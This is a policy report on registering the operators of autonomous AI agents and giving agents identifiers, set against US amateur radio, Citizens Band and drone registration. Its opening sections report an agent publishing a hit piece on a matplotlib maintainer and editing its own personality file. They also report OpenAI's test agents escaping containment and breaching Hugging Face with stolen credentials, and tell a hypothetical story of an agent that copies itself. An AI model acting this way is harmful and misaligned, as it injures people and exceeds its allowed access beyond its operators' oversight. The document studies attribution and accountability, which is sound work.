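# Registering the people who run autonomous AI agents, and giving the agents identifiers

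## What registration and identifiers are for

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that takes a general instruction, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts and controls it. Since early 2026, free software has let private individuals run such agents for days at a time with very little supervision. The people an agent affects may have no way to find out who runs it. Registration and identifiers are two remedies that are often proposed. Registration means entering a person or thing in a record that an authority or other registrar can consult. An identifier is a mark or code that a thing carries or sends so that someone can look it up in such a record. Governments have tried both with radio operators and drones, and some lawyers and computer scientists now want them for agents.

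In February 2026 one of these agents published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. According to Simon Willison's (2026) summary of 12 February, an account named crabby-rathbun had proposed a minor performance improvement on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. Shambaugh closed the request, and the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. Shambaugh had written up the task for beginners, which he says took longer than making the change would have.

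The fullest account comes from the victim, Shambaugh, whose series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, open-source agent software then about two weeks old. GitHub activity data showed the agent's account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. Eight hours in, it published an attack on Shambaugh of about 1,100 words. Shambaugh took this pattern of activity as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. The post also persuaded some readers, as about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side.

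At first nobody claimed the agent. Shambaugh asked its owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove ownership by sending a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, and Shambaugh's posts never give a name. The operator could publish on the agent's blog, which is decent evidence of control. Nearly everything else is known only from the operator, who said that the agent was a "social experiment", that it ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that it switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything it did. The operator also said a typical instruction was "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location and demographic but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt.

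Five months later, a much better equipped victim, Hugging Face, had a similar problem. The company, which hosts AI models and datasets, had a break-in that lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and had reported the matter to law enforcement, but it did not know which AI model was behind the attack or whose model it was. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test.

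OpenAI did not know at first either that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask if it was affected by the attack, apparently unaware of this. On 19 July OpenAI connected a break-in on its own systems with its testing. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in the investigation, and learned that the two incidents were the same incident when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) likewise reports OpenAI's statement that it had not realised its test was connected to the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. Axios also reports that in early July, days before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal investigation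 found that OpenAI's agents had compromised a file repository on the company's own systems, and that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

Both victims lacked attribution, the technical term for tracing an act back to the person responsible for it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hugging Face case to explain why attribution fails. The victim sees the harmful traffic, and the company that hosts the model holds logs linked to a customer account. But the victim can't tell from the traffic which company to ask, and the company can't tell from the victim's report which of its many sessions to check.

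The two incidents lacked different information, though. Shambaugh had the agent's stable account name but no record linking it to a person. Hugging Face was dealing with agents whose operator was known throughout the industry, but nothing linked the agents to that operator. A register of operators would not have helped Hugging Face. An identifier might have, if the agents had kept sending one after they escaped their test environment and were using stolen credentials, which seems doubtful.

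### Four instruments

Public debate often conflates several measures that work differently. A Temple University summary of research on firearms law distinguishes registration, which requires someone to keep a record of ownership, from licensing, which requires a person to get the government's authorisation before buying. There are four instruments if we also separate records of people from records of things and include the newer idea of things that identify themselves.

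| Instrument | What the rule demands | What it is good for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing a person | Permission before acting, often after an examination | Excluding the unqualified; deterring holders, who can lose the licence | Who committed a particular act |
| Registering a person | An entry in a record, with no test of skill | Deterring people who expect an act to lead back to them | Which of the registered people did it |
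| Registering a thing | A number on the thing and an owner's name beside it in a record | Tracing, once somebody has read the number | Who was using the thing at the time |
| Making the thing identify itself while it acts | An identifier sent or shown during use | Informing people nearby while it matters | Who is behind the identifier, unless a record exists |

Licensing is the only one of the four that shuts people out in advance, which is also the main complaint against it. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) used American medicine to argue that blocking entry to any field gives people an incentive to find ways round the block, and gave the rise of osteopathy and chiropractic as partial examples. Getting round a licence for running agents would be far easier than founding a rival profession, since an unlicensed person could download the software. Friedman imagined a world without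 medical licences, in which anyone could practise but would be legally and financially liable for harm done through fraud or negligence. Such liability depends on knowing who was responsible. Patients usually know who treated them, but Shambaugh did not know who ran the agent. So even someone who accepts Friedman's case against licensing has a reason to care about attribution.

Registering people costs much less and excludes nobody, but a register doesn't show which person runs a given agent. If the operator in the matplotlib case had registered along with fifty thousand others, Shambaugh would have had a list of names and no way to tell which was the operator's. Registering might still have made the operator more careful beforehand, but only if the operator believed that someone could connect them with what their agent did.

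A register of things links each thing to its owner. Krug (1970), in a survey for a firearms industry body, defined firearms registration in its simplest form as recording serial numbers so that a gun can be traced to its owner, and added that it hardly ever exists in this form because governments usually combine it with licensing of owners. An identifier can also lead to a thing's history. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an early proposal for agent identifiers, gives the example of an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the aircraft's incident and maintenance records and so helps regulators and operators judge whether it is safe. It suggests similar uses for an AI system's identifier: deciding whether to deal with the system, investigating a complaint about it, and working out who is liable if a third party had hijacked it.

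A serial number helps only someone close enough to read it, so regulators turned to self-identification for drones. The US aviation regulator's proposal, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Federal Register, 2019), defined remote identification as a drone's ability to send out its identity and position during a flight, so that people below and others using the airspace can pick them up. The equivalent for an agent would be a code attached to its emails, web requests or payments. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) compare such a code to a licence plate. The code means little by itself, but the agent's counterparty (the person, website or business it deals with) can take it to a registry, which can link it to the agent's principal, the legal person on whose behalf the agent acts.

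An identifier could also let a platform stop only the agent that is doing damage, a use that the comparisons with people and cars do not really suggest. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent identifiers to the process numbers that an operating system uses to track running programs and to restrict or monitor one without affecting the others. The same paper concedes that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users.

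Tracing therefore needs at least two of the four: an identifier that the victim can see and a record that links it to a name. Exclusion needs someone to check licences at the point of use. No combination of the four settles who was at fault. Even after reading the operator's account, Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent had written the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, 20 percent that the operator had directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human had been posing as an agent throughout. A register would have supplied the operator's name, but a court would still have had to decide which of these had happened. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the underlying problem as one of timing, because the responsible person is liable for the agent's acts but absent when it acts, and the agent itself cannot be sanctioned.

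### Why agents are harder to identify than people or vehicles

A person has one body and a car has one chassis, so each is in only one place at a time, and a number assigned to either normally stays with it. Registers of people and vehicles rely on this, but their rules seldom mention it because it is taken for granted.

It is not obvious what an agent's identifier should attach to. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates several candidates. One is the underlying trained model, but thousands of unrelated operators may use the same model. Another is the configuration, meaning the instructions, personality file and tools that an operator has given the agent. This is closest to what most people mean by "an agent", but the operator can change any part of it. A third is the running process on a particular machine, which may last only seconds, and a single configuration can have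 thousands of processes running at once. The last is the authority that a person or firm has delegated to the agent. This leads back to somebody with legal standing, but no standard in use yet can verify it once the agent has passed a task to a second agent and the second has passed it to a third.

Copying causes the most trouble for identifiers. Anyone who holds an agent's files can duplicate it, identifier included, at almost no cost, and the two copies may then do different things under the same identifier. Criminals clone licence plates too, but they need a second car to use them. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce uniqueness among copies without tying each one to a piece of hardware, which would remove much of the convenience of software that runs anywhere.

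Splitting is harder still, because the agent can do it without asking. *How to Count AIs*, a law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, opens with an invented story set in 2030. A user agrees to let an agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's system and brings in a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later two FBI agents come to the door, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and the logs show that an agent whose name nobody recognises approved the decisive step. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen. They call tying an AI's act to a human "thin" identity, and telling the agents themselves apart "thick" identity. A register of operators needs only the thin kind. *Law at the Speed of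 AI* also observes that, under present arrangements, an agent can create further agents with no registration and no record of the legal authority under which each acts.

Unlike cars in a vehicle register, agents with different owners can also merge into one. Hadfield and colleagues want any identifier scheme to track an agent's genealogy through forks, clones and mergers, and to work equally well for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

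Even an agent that never copies itself may stop matching its entry in a register. MJ Rathbun's personality came from a text file that OpenClaw's default instructions invite the agent to revise. By the time the operator published the file, it contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and the operator did not know when either had been added. The underlying models had also changed. A register entry that listed the agent's model and configuration on its first day would have been out of date by the day of the attack. Only the operator had stayed the same, which is an argument for building a register around operators and letting the details of their agents change.

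*Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that an internet address may not reliably identify a particular agent. When an agent uses a model hosted by a company, that company's logs link the agent to an account. No such logs exist when the operator runs the model on a private machine, and the tracing method proposed by Chocron and colleagues does not cover these agents. Firms do not keep much better track of their own agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared access keys.

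Chocron and colleagues, who want better tracing, say that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, because they act through the same accounts and networks and leave much the same traces, and attacks by people are also hard to attribute. In their view, investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, financial trails and court orders. They think the main problem is volume, because each case needs a separate investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them. Shambaugh made a broader complaint, calling the agent untraceable. We cannot tell from the matplotlib case who is right, because Shambaugh chose not to follow up the clues in public, and the posts describe no attempt to get a court order. If Chocron and colleagues are right, there is less reason to register every private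 operator than there first appears, and more reason to give victims a quick way to reach the company hosting the model.

### Compliance rates and the number of people bound

Whether any of these instruments works depends on the compliance rate, which is the number of people who follow the rule divided by the number it binds. A registrar can count those who follow it fairly easily, by counting entries after removing duplicates and people who have since given up the activity. The number bound by the rule is harder to find, because people who ignore a duty to register do not appear in the register, and usually no other list of them exists.

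Researchers can estimate compliance with a registration rule in several ways. They can start from sales or downloads, but these figures include people who never used the product and leave out people who bought it second-hand or copied it. They can run a survey, but some respondents will not admit to breaking a rule. They can also check a sample of what is in use and see how many carry a valid number. This measures the share of activity that complies, which can differ a good deal from the share of people who comply, because someone who runs a hundred unregistered agents will appear in the sample far more often than someone who runs one.

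Suppose that a country orders private operators of agents to register, and 60,000 do. If a survey suggests that 80,000 people have run an agent in the past month, the compliance rate is 75 percent. If download figures suggest that 400,000 people have installed the software, the rate is 15 percent. Both ways of counting are defensible, and which is right depends partly on whether the rule binds someone who installed an agent and tried it once. The two rates also call for different policies. The authority might be able to register the missing 20,000 people with reminders and a few fines, but if 340,000 are missing, most of the people bound by the rule are ignoring it.

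The spread gets much wider if the rule counts agents instead of operators. Suppose there are 80,000 operators, the lower figure, and each one's agent splits into eighteen, like the agent in Arbel and colleagues' story. The rule would then cover 1.44 million agents. If each of the 60,000 registered operators entered one agent and left out the copies, the compliance rate would be about 4 percent, compared with 75 percent in the survey, although no operator had done anything differently.

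Published figures on agents don't show how many private operators there are, since they mostly count something else. Hadfield and colleagues cite a report by Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700 percent. But one busy agent can make millions of requests. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities inside firms, which found 144 of them for every human one, but that category includes far more than autonomous agents. Estimating the number of private operators from either figure would require guessing how many agents each person runs and how busy each agent is.

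## Amateur radio and Citizens Band licensing

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has licensed two kinds of private radio user in the United States, with very different results. Radio amateurs must pass an examination. Their licensing system is more than a century old and, from what can be observed, still works. Users of Citizens Band (CB), a short-range voice service for the general public, only had to fill in a form and pay a fee. By 1975 so many of them were ignoring the rules that the FCC described the service as chaotic, and in 1983 it stopped licensing them. A duty to register AI agents would bind private people with cheap equipment, much as CB licensing did, so it matters why the two services turned out differently.

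### The amateur licence and its call sign

Amateur licensing in the United States goes back to the Radio Act of 1912. Until then anyone in the country could build and use a transmitter, and amateurs often interfered with ships and naval stations. Congress passed the Act four months after the Titanic sank. It required a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor and confined private stations to wavelengths of 200 metres or less, which engineers at the time thought nearly worthless for long distances.

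To pass the examination for the entry-level Technician class, an applicant must correctly answer at least 26 of 35 multiple-choice questions on the rules, operating practice and basic electronics. Two higher classes, General and Amateur Extra, require further examinations and give access to more frequencies. The FCC leaves the examining to licensed amateurs who volunteer. At least three of them run each session, and their coordinating bodies publish every question in advance. In *Recent News* (2026), the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the national association of radio amateurs, announced a new set of Technician questions for use from July 2026. The FCC dropped the last Morse code test in 2007 and introduced a $35 application fee in 2022. A licence lasts ten years, and the holder can renew it without another examination.

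Each licence comes with a call sign, such as WA7CQ. Amateurs must send their call sign at least every ten minutes during a contact and again at the end. Anyone who hears it can look it up in the FCC's public database and find the holder's name and mailing address. Amateur radio therefore has the two things that tracing requires, an identifier and a public record of who holds it. But most amateur radios do not add the call sign to voice transmissions automatically, so an operator who wants to stay anonymous can leave it out.

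ARRL's *FCC License Counts* (2026) lists 735,304 active amateur licences held by individuals on 10 April 2026, about half of them Technician licences. This is slightly fewer than the 755,430 that ARRL's *US Amateur Radio Population Grows Slightly in 2018* (2019) reported for the end of 2018.

The number of people on the air is probably a good deal lower. *U. S. Amateur Radio Data*, a hobbyist's statistics site, describes a mailing in August 2016 to 238 people whom the FCC listed as active licensees. The postal service returned 62 of the letters, or 26 percent. The site's author thinks most of these people had died, and so estimates that the true number of amateurs was closer to 558,000. Some had presumably moved, and 238 letters is a small sample, so this correction may be too large. But a wrong address makes an operator harder to trace, whatever the reason for it. It seems unavoidable that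 some records will go out of date when licences last ten years and nobody checks them in between.

### From an advisory notice to a fine

Enforcement usually begins with other amateurs. For more than 85 years, ARRL's volunteer Official Observers listened for violations. A new program replaced them because the FCC had closed several regional offices and cut its field staff. Under the agreement described in ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program*, ARRL trains and vets volunteers, who monitor the bands and collect evidence, and the FCC gives priority to the cases they develop. ARRL's written policy for the program allows at most 250 monitors, keeps their names from the public and accredits them for up to three years at a time.

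When a monitor hears a violation, the program's coordinator can send the operator an advisory notice to try to settle the matter informally before the FCC gets involved. The typical offence is minor. Cases in ARRL's *November 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) include signals that took up too much bandwidth and General-licence operators using frequencies reserved for the Extra class. The coordinator also writes to operators who have behaved well. ARRL's *New Volunteer Monitor Program is Up and Running* reports that of 30 open cases in the program's early months, five concerned good operators, and none of the rule-breaking cases had yet gone to the FCC.

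Two of the monitors had also written software that watched frequencies popular for FT8, a digital mode in which computers exchange short messages containing call signs. The software alerted them when a licence had expired or when an operator was outside the privileges of their class, which had happened about half a dozen times. This is probably the closest thing in amateur radio to what people want from agent identifiers, since a machine reads the identifier, checks it against a public register and flags any mismatch. It works because FT8 users routinely send their call signs, but someone using another person's valid call sign would pass the check.

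The program issues few notices. Monitors logged 4,439 hours in January 2021 and the coordinator issued 11 notices, according to ARRL's *January 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021). ARRL's *February 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) lists 3,920 hours and 10 notices, so both months had about one notice for every 400 hours of listening. Monitoring reached a record 6,221 hours in October 2021, and a report reposted by This Week in Amateur Radio (2022) gives 3,775 hours for June 2022.

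If informal contact fails, the case goes to the FCC, whose agents can locate a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal. The agency may then send a formal warning. ARRL's *FCC Issues Notice of Violation for Unauthorized One-Way Transmissions* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the FCC issued a notice of violation to a licensed amateur in Florida for alleged unauthorised transmissions and for refusing to let agents inspect the station. For serious cases, the FCC proposes a fine in a notice of apparent liability, considers the operator's reply, and issues a forfeiture order if it is not persuaded. ARRL's *Licensee Hit with $24,000 Fine for Jamming Net, Failure to ID* covers a proposed fine against a California amateur. In late 2022, FCC agents traced signals to the amateur's home and heard recordings played without a call sign over other people's scheduled conversation.

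Licensees can also lose the licence itself, so enforcement seems stronger than the small number of fines would suggest. The FCC can sometimes achieve this without a formal revocation by holding up a renewal. ARRL's *April 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* (2021) mentions an applicant in Quakertown, Pennsylvania, whose renewal was held up after complaints and who therefore had no right to transmit. ARRL's *FCC Consent Decree Requires Radio Amateur to Relinquish His License* (2014) reports a 2014 settlement in which a Florida amateur gave up his licence and agreed to pay $1,000 in instalments. He had originally faced a $25,000 fine for interfering with a sheriff's radio system, but the FCC concluded that he could not pay it.

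### The Idaho wildfire case

The best-documented recent fine concerns a wildfire near Elk River, Idaho, in July 2021. The US Forest Service and Idaho's Department of Lands were using the frequency 151.145 MHz to direct firefighting aircraft over about 1,000 acres. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2025) describes how, on 17 and 18 July, a man calling himself "comm tech" broke in to warn the crews about hazards at a radio repeater site and said he was at the Elk River airstrip. On the second afternoon the fire's operations chief drove from the fire to the airstrip, found Jason Frawley there and told him to stop transmitting.

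Frawley held an Extra licence, the highest class, and owned a company that held nine radio licences, according to ARRL's *FCC Proposes Record $34,000 Fine for Alleged Interference and Unauthorized Transmissions* (2022). He admitted to a Forest Service agent that he had used the frequency without authorisation. The FCC proposed the fine in June 2022, and Frawley contested it. He said that he had made six transmissions, not eight, that they had lasted less than a minute in total, including the firefighters' replies, and that he had not interrupted anyone. He also said that he had been trying to help, had a clean record and could not afford to pay.

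The FCC rejected all of this. It calculates fines by the day in such cases, so the number of transmissions made no difference. It fined Frawley $10,000 for each of two days of unauthorised operation and $7,000 for each of two days of interference. Under its reading of the law, he interfered "willfully" if he meant to transmit, even if he meant no harm. The agency accepted that his finances alone could have supported a lower fine, but thought the danger to firefighters outweighed them. It released the final order in January 2025, nearly three and a half years after the fire, with one commissioner dissenting.

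The register did very little to help catch Frawley. The operations chief found him because he had announced where he was, and the name he used on air was not in any database. If he had sent his call sign, the chief could have looked up a name and an address in Lewiston, but not his position at the airstrip. The licensing examination did not prevent the offence either, but holding a licence meant that he clearly knew the rules, which made it easier to reject his excuses.

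In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that FCC forfeiture orders, which impose fines, are not binding by themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a person who receives one can decline to pay and wait to be sued. The Justice Department has five years from the order to sue, and it must prove the case to a jury from scratch. In the meantime the debt accrues no interest, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against the person in its other proceedings. The Congressional Research Service thinks more people may now refuse to pay, though a trial is expensive for the defendant too.

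Jack Gerritsen of Bell, California, shows how little the system can do about someone determined to stay on the air. He passed the Technician examination in 2001, but the FCC took back his licence days later after realising he had been convicted of interfering with public safety radio. According to Amateur Radio Newsline's *Unlicensed Radio Operator Gets Newest Warning From FCC*, he kept transmitting, was fined $21,000 for interfering with communications about a sailing vessel in distress, and in 2006, at the age of 70, was sentenced to seven years in prison. In March 2026, FCC agents responding to complaints from amateurs traced an unlicensed signal to his home. The operator said on air that "Jack is back", according to the FCC's *Notice of Unlicensed Operation* (2026), which gave him ten days to respond.

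### Compliance and cheap handheld radios

Nobody seems to have measured a compliance rate for amateur radio, and nobody knows how many people transmit on amateur frequencies without a licence. The monitors' figures can't supply either number, because monitors choose where to listen and may hear one station or fifty in an hour. They also have trouble writing to anyone who sends no call sign, so the notices go mostly to licensed people with technical faults, which may make the service look more orderly than it is.

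One notice from 2022 shows how much the system depends on past registration. This Week in Amateur Radio reports that a man in Indian Hills, California, received a notice for transmitting from a high-altitude balloon more than a year after the FCC cancelled his licence. The balloon used a system that normally sends a call sign with each position report, which is presumably how the monitors identified him. Someone who had never held a licence would have been much harder to identify.

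This matters more now that handheld radios able to transmit on amateur frequencies sell online for about $30, usually with no check that the buyer holds a licence. Owning one and listening to it are both legal without a licence, so sales figures would be a poor measure of how many people transmit illegally. The available evidence consists of scattered individual cases. Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, describes one in which a Virginia sheriff's office and the FCC traced interference on the county's public safety system to a handheld radio, and the FCC issued a notice of unlicensed operation. Such cases show that unlicensed transmission happens and can be dangerous, but there could be a few thousand unlicensed users or several hundred thousand.

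### The boom and the 1975 audit

The FCC created a citizens radio service in 1945 but had issued only 40,000 licences by 1958, mainly because there was no suitable cheap equipment for the frequencies it had assigned. That year it added a new class of service, which people came to call Citizens Band (CB), on frequencies where inexpensive sets would work. This history comes from GAO's *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), a report to Congress by its audit office, now the Government Accountability Office. In the first half of 1975, the number of licences rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million, covering almost 6 million transmitters.

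A CB licence was closer to registration than to an amateur licence. Applicants took no examination and did not have to show that they needed a radio, and one FCC official said that an examiner could spend about two minutes on each application. Early in 1975 the FCC cut the price of a five-year licence from $20 to $4, which was less than the $5.35 the government charged for a printed copy of the rules. GAO expected the lower fee to bring in some unlicensed users. Licence numbers jumped in the same months, but CB was also becoming a craze, so it is hard to say how much the fee contributed.

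CB operators had call signs too and were supposed to announce them at the beginning and end of each transmission. Many went by names like Silver Fox and Mule Skinner instead. In fiscal year 1974 the FCC cited 9,600 violations, and failure to give a call sign was the most common, with 2,398. These counts understate the problem, because the FCC often heard violations but could not identify the operators to cite them. In fiscal year 1975 it received 31,000 complaints about CB, 55 percent of all its radio interference complaints.

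The auditors found no reliable count of unlicensed users, only partial figures. When the FCC inspected trucks with CB sets, nearly 57 percent of the operators had no licence. The FCC thought that about a third of serious violators were unlicensed, while other estimates ran from 50 to 80 percent of all violators. Only the truck figure is a share of users, and truckers had more reason than most to avoid a licence, since many used CB to warn each other about police radar and weighing stations. If 57 percent of all users had been unlicensed, there would have been about 2 million of them alongside the 1.5 million licence holders, but the true number may have been well below that.

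The penalties made matters worse. A 1962 law let the FCC fine CB operators $100 for each rule they wilfully broke, up to $500, but only if they held a licence. An unlicensed operator who did the same thing normally got a warning letter, because the only stronger option was criminal prosecution, which the FCC considered too severe for most cases. Buying a $20 licence therefore made a person easier to punish, and GAO said this needed correcting.

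The FCC did not collect much from licensed operators either. From 1972 to 1974 it assessed 2,272 fines worth $488,000 and received 1,377 payments worth $105,902, about 22% of the total assessed. Most of the shortfall arose because the agency routinely reduced $100 fines to $25 until June 1975. It generally did not pursue people who refused to pay, because federal prosecutors did not want to take cases over such small sums. In 1974 it assessed 1,159 fines, roughly one for every thousand licences.

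Finding violators was slow. The FCC had planned 13 travelling teams with direction-finding equipment but had money for only four, and the auditors watched them take up to an hour to locate a single operator. The teams measured the success of each visit by comparing violations before and after it, but they often did the second count on a Sunday evening, when people used CB differently anyway. Some of the work was dangerous. In Columbus, Ohio, an operator hit an FCC representative during an inspection and threatened to use a gun, and the city attorney declined to prosecute.

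As one remedy, the FCC was considering a rule that every CB transmitter must contain an automatic transmitter identification system, which would send a code whether the user wanted it to or not. The current debate about identifiers for AI agents is quite similar, and the same idea also came up later for drones. In its written reply to the auditors, the FCC listed the difficulties. A code would be useful only if somebody also registered each transmitter to its user and updated the entry whenever the set changed hands. Because the rule would not apply to the millions of sets already in use, it would take six to eight years before most transmitters had the system. Some users would also alter their sets to defeat it.

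All three problems also apply to agents, though not equally. Software is replaced faster than radios, so old versions might disappear sooner. Software is also easier to alter, at least when it is open-source, because removing an identifier may require changing one line of code rather than soldering.

### The end of CB licensing

In 1975 the FCC responded partly by allowing what people were already doing. Its rules had banned hobby use and idle conversation on CB since 1965, and violations had risen after the ban. In August 1975 it removed chitchat from the list of prohibited uses and decided to generally stop monitoring conversations just to check whether they were hobby talk. It also asked Congress to extend its fining power to unlicensed operators, and Congress did so in 1978.

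Kates writes in *Citizens Band (CB) Radio* that CB had 20 million enthusiasts by 1977, and that the fad was over when the FCC ended the licensing requirement in 1983. The timing is a little surprising, because the requirement should have been easier to enforce once fewer people used CB and the legal gap had been closed. This suggests that the licence did very little that the FCC still wanted.

Today almost anyone of any age may use CB without an individual licence, and the FCC explicitly permits on-air pseudonyms. Users must still follow operating rules and use a transmitter of a type the FCC has certified. In effect, the agency gave up keeping track of CB users and relies on controlling what manufacturers may sell.

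People have also evaded controls on the equipment. In comments to the FCC, ARRL (2010) complained about unlicensed people who used modified or illegally imported CB sets on amateur frequencies. CB shops and truck stops sold these sets openly, often labelled as amateur equipment, which mostly needs no certification. The association blamed weak enforcement against sellers and thought the rules were generally adequate. It has an interest in keeping CB users off its members' frequencies, but the loophole it described is real, and rules for agents would have a similar one. If a rule covered "autonomous agents" and exempted "developer tools", sellers would have a reason to label their agents as developer tools.

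### Why the outcomes differed

The two services differed in many ways at once, as the table shows, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause.

| | Amateur radio today | Citizens Band in 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Yes | No |
| Fee | $35 for ten years | $4 for five years, down from $20 |
| Licences | 735,304 | 1.5 million |
| Arrivals | 31,576 new licences in 2018 | Net gain of 400,000 in six months |
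| Penalty for unlicensed use | Fine or prosecution | Warning letter, rarely prosecution |
| Who listens for violations | Up to 250 volunteers, and FCC agents | Four travelling FCC teams |

But conditions also changed within each service over time, and those changes help to narrow things down.

Cheap equipment clearly explains why CB grew, since the service stayed tiny while sets were expensive and took off after 1958. It is less clear whether cheap equipment also explains the rule-breaking. Amateur handhelds now sell for about $30, and compliance on the amateur bands has not visibly collapsed. But this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the people most likely to break the rules with a $30 radio are also missing from every count.

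The number of users explains less than it first appears to. In mid-1975, when the FCC was already calling violations rampant, CB had only about twice as many licences as amateur radio has now. The rate of arrival differs much more, with CB gaining newcomers around 25 times as fast as amateur radio. A community can plausibly teach its habits to 30,000 newcomers a year but not to 800,000. But violations had already increased after the 1965 rules, well before the boom of 1974, so the newcomers probably made an existing problem worse.

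The most obvious difference is the examination, which makes sure that amateurs have at least read the rules. CB users had no such preparation, but the worst offenders usually know the rules anyway. Frawley held the top licence, Gerritsen passed the entry examination, and a CB user could tell without any training that "Mule Skinner" was not a call sign. The examination has also become easier since the Morse test was dropped, with no obvious decline in conduct, although again nobody has measured it. The examination may matter more as a filter, because people willing to study for a few weeks are probably more committed to the hobby. They have also put effort into earning a licence that they would not want to lose.

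The benefits of holding a licence seem more important. An amateur licence gives access to long-distance frequencies, allows up to 1,500 watts of power compared with about 4 for CB, and comes with a call sign that other amateurs expect to hear before they'll talk for long. Amateurs who lose their licence have to give up the hobby or pursue it in hiding. A CB set worked just as well without a licence, and until 1978 the main practical effect of having a licence was exposure to fines. Fixing the penalties made it riskier to be unlicensed but gave licence holders nothing new, and it did not save CB licensing, which fits this explanation.

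The content of the rules also mattered. Amateurs may chat about more or less whatever they like, while CB users who wanted to chat had to pretend for ten years that they were conducting necessary business. In a GAO survey of business users, 80 percent listed congestion from hobby talk among the reasons for not renewing a licence. The congestion harmed the people the service was meant for, but it also shows that most of the other users wanted CB for hobby talk, and a licensing system that forbids the main use people buy the equipment for will not get much cooperation.

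Self-policing does not by itself explain the difference between amateur radio and CB, because it depends on several things that CB lacked. It costs the government little, and GAO counted the peer influence of CB clubs among the forces the FCC had failed to use. But users have to know who is misbehaving, which requires call signs, and they have to want the rule enforced. Amateurs have reason to want this because they suffer directly from one another's interference. Many truckers, however, valued CB for helping them avoid the police. Of the 45 states that answered GAO's auditors, 42 reported people using CB to break the law or avoid law enforcement. A club of such users would have been more likely to protect its members than to report them. Volunteers also need backing from somebody with real powers, and the amateur monitors have an FCC that can withhold a renewal.

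The value of the licence therefore looks like the main cause. Self-policing seems to be largely a result of that value, and the examination seems to help mostly by slowing arrivals and making the loss of a licence more serious. This judgement rests on only two cases, and a good survey of unlicensed handheld users could overturn it. If it is right, a duty to register agents with no benefit attached has the same weakness as the CB licence, because an agent runs equally well without registration and registering makes its operator easier to punish. Operators would have more reason to register if websites or payment companies gave registered agents access that unregistered agents did not get.

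### Keeping newcomers out

People usually object that licensing shuts out those who would have done no harm, and this objection has some force for radio. CB existed for people who did not qualify for other services or could not afford them, and GAO accepted that strict licensing would hinder many legitimate uses. A parent who wants to talk to a child two streets away has no reason to learn antenna theory. Amateur radio has fewer than a million licensees after more than a hundred years, while CB attracted 20 million enthusiasts within two decades of the change to cheaper frequencies.

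Defenders of the amateur system can answer that the barrier to getting a license is low and that many people get one. The questions are public, the fee is modest, and volunteers hold examinations nationwide. ARRL's *US Amateur Radio Numbers Reach an All-Time High* reports 7,216 examination sessions under the association's program in 2014 and more than 33,000 new licensees that year. In its 2010 comments, ARRL recommended that CB users who wanted to talk over long distances take the amateur examination, now that it no longer required Morse code.

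These figures count the people who took up amateur radio, though, and there is no comparable figure for those who looked at the examination and gave up. The better reply is that the United States does not require an examination for all radio use. Someone put off by it can buy a certified CB set and start talking the same day, with less power and a shorter range. The examination is required only for equipment that can do more damage. A rule for agents could similarly exempt the less capable ones. Drawing the line would be hard, since the agent that attacked Shambaugh used little more than a GitHub account and a blog.

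## Drone registration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened an online register of small drones on 21 December 2015, three decades after the FCC stopped licensing CB users. Like CB licensing, the register covers private people with cheap equipment, and registration costs little and requires no examination. The register has several hundred thousand current entries, but the FAA does not know how many drone owners are missing from it. An outside panel found in 2020 that the agency had taken few actions against people who had not registered.

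### Who must register

The FAA wrote its drone registration rule in about three months. Shops were about to sell many affordable drones for Christmas, often to people who had never flown anything, and the existing paper register for aircraft could not have handled the applications. The FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a report to Congress, recounts this history and encloses a study by a panel of the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit body that advises government.

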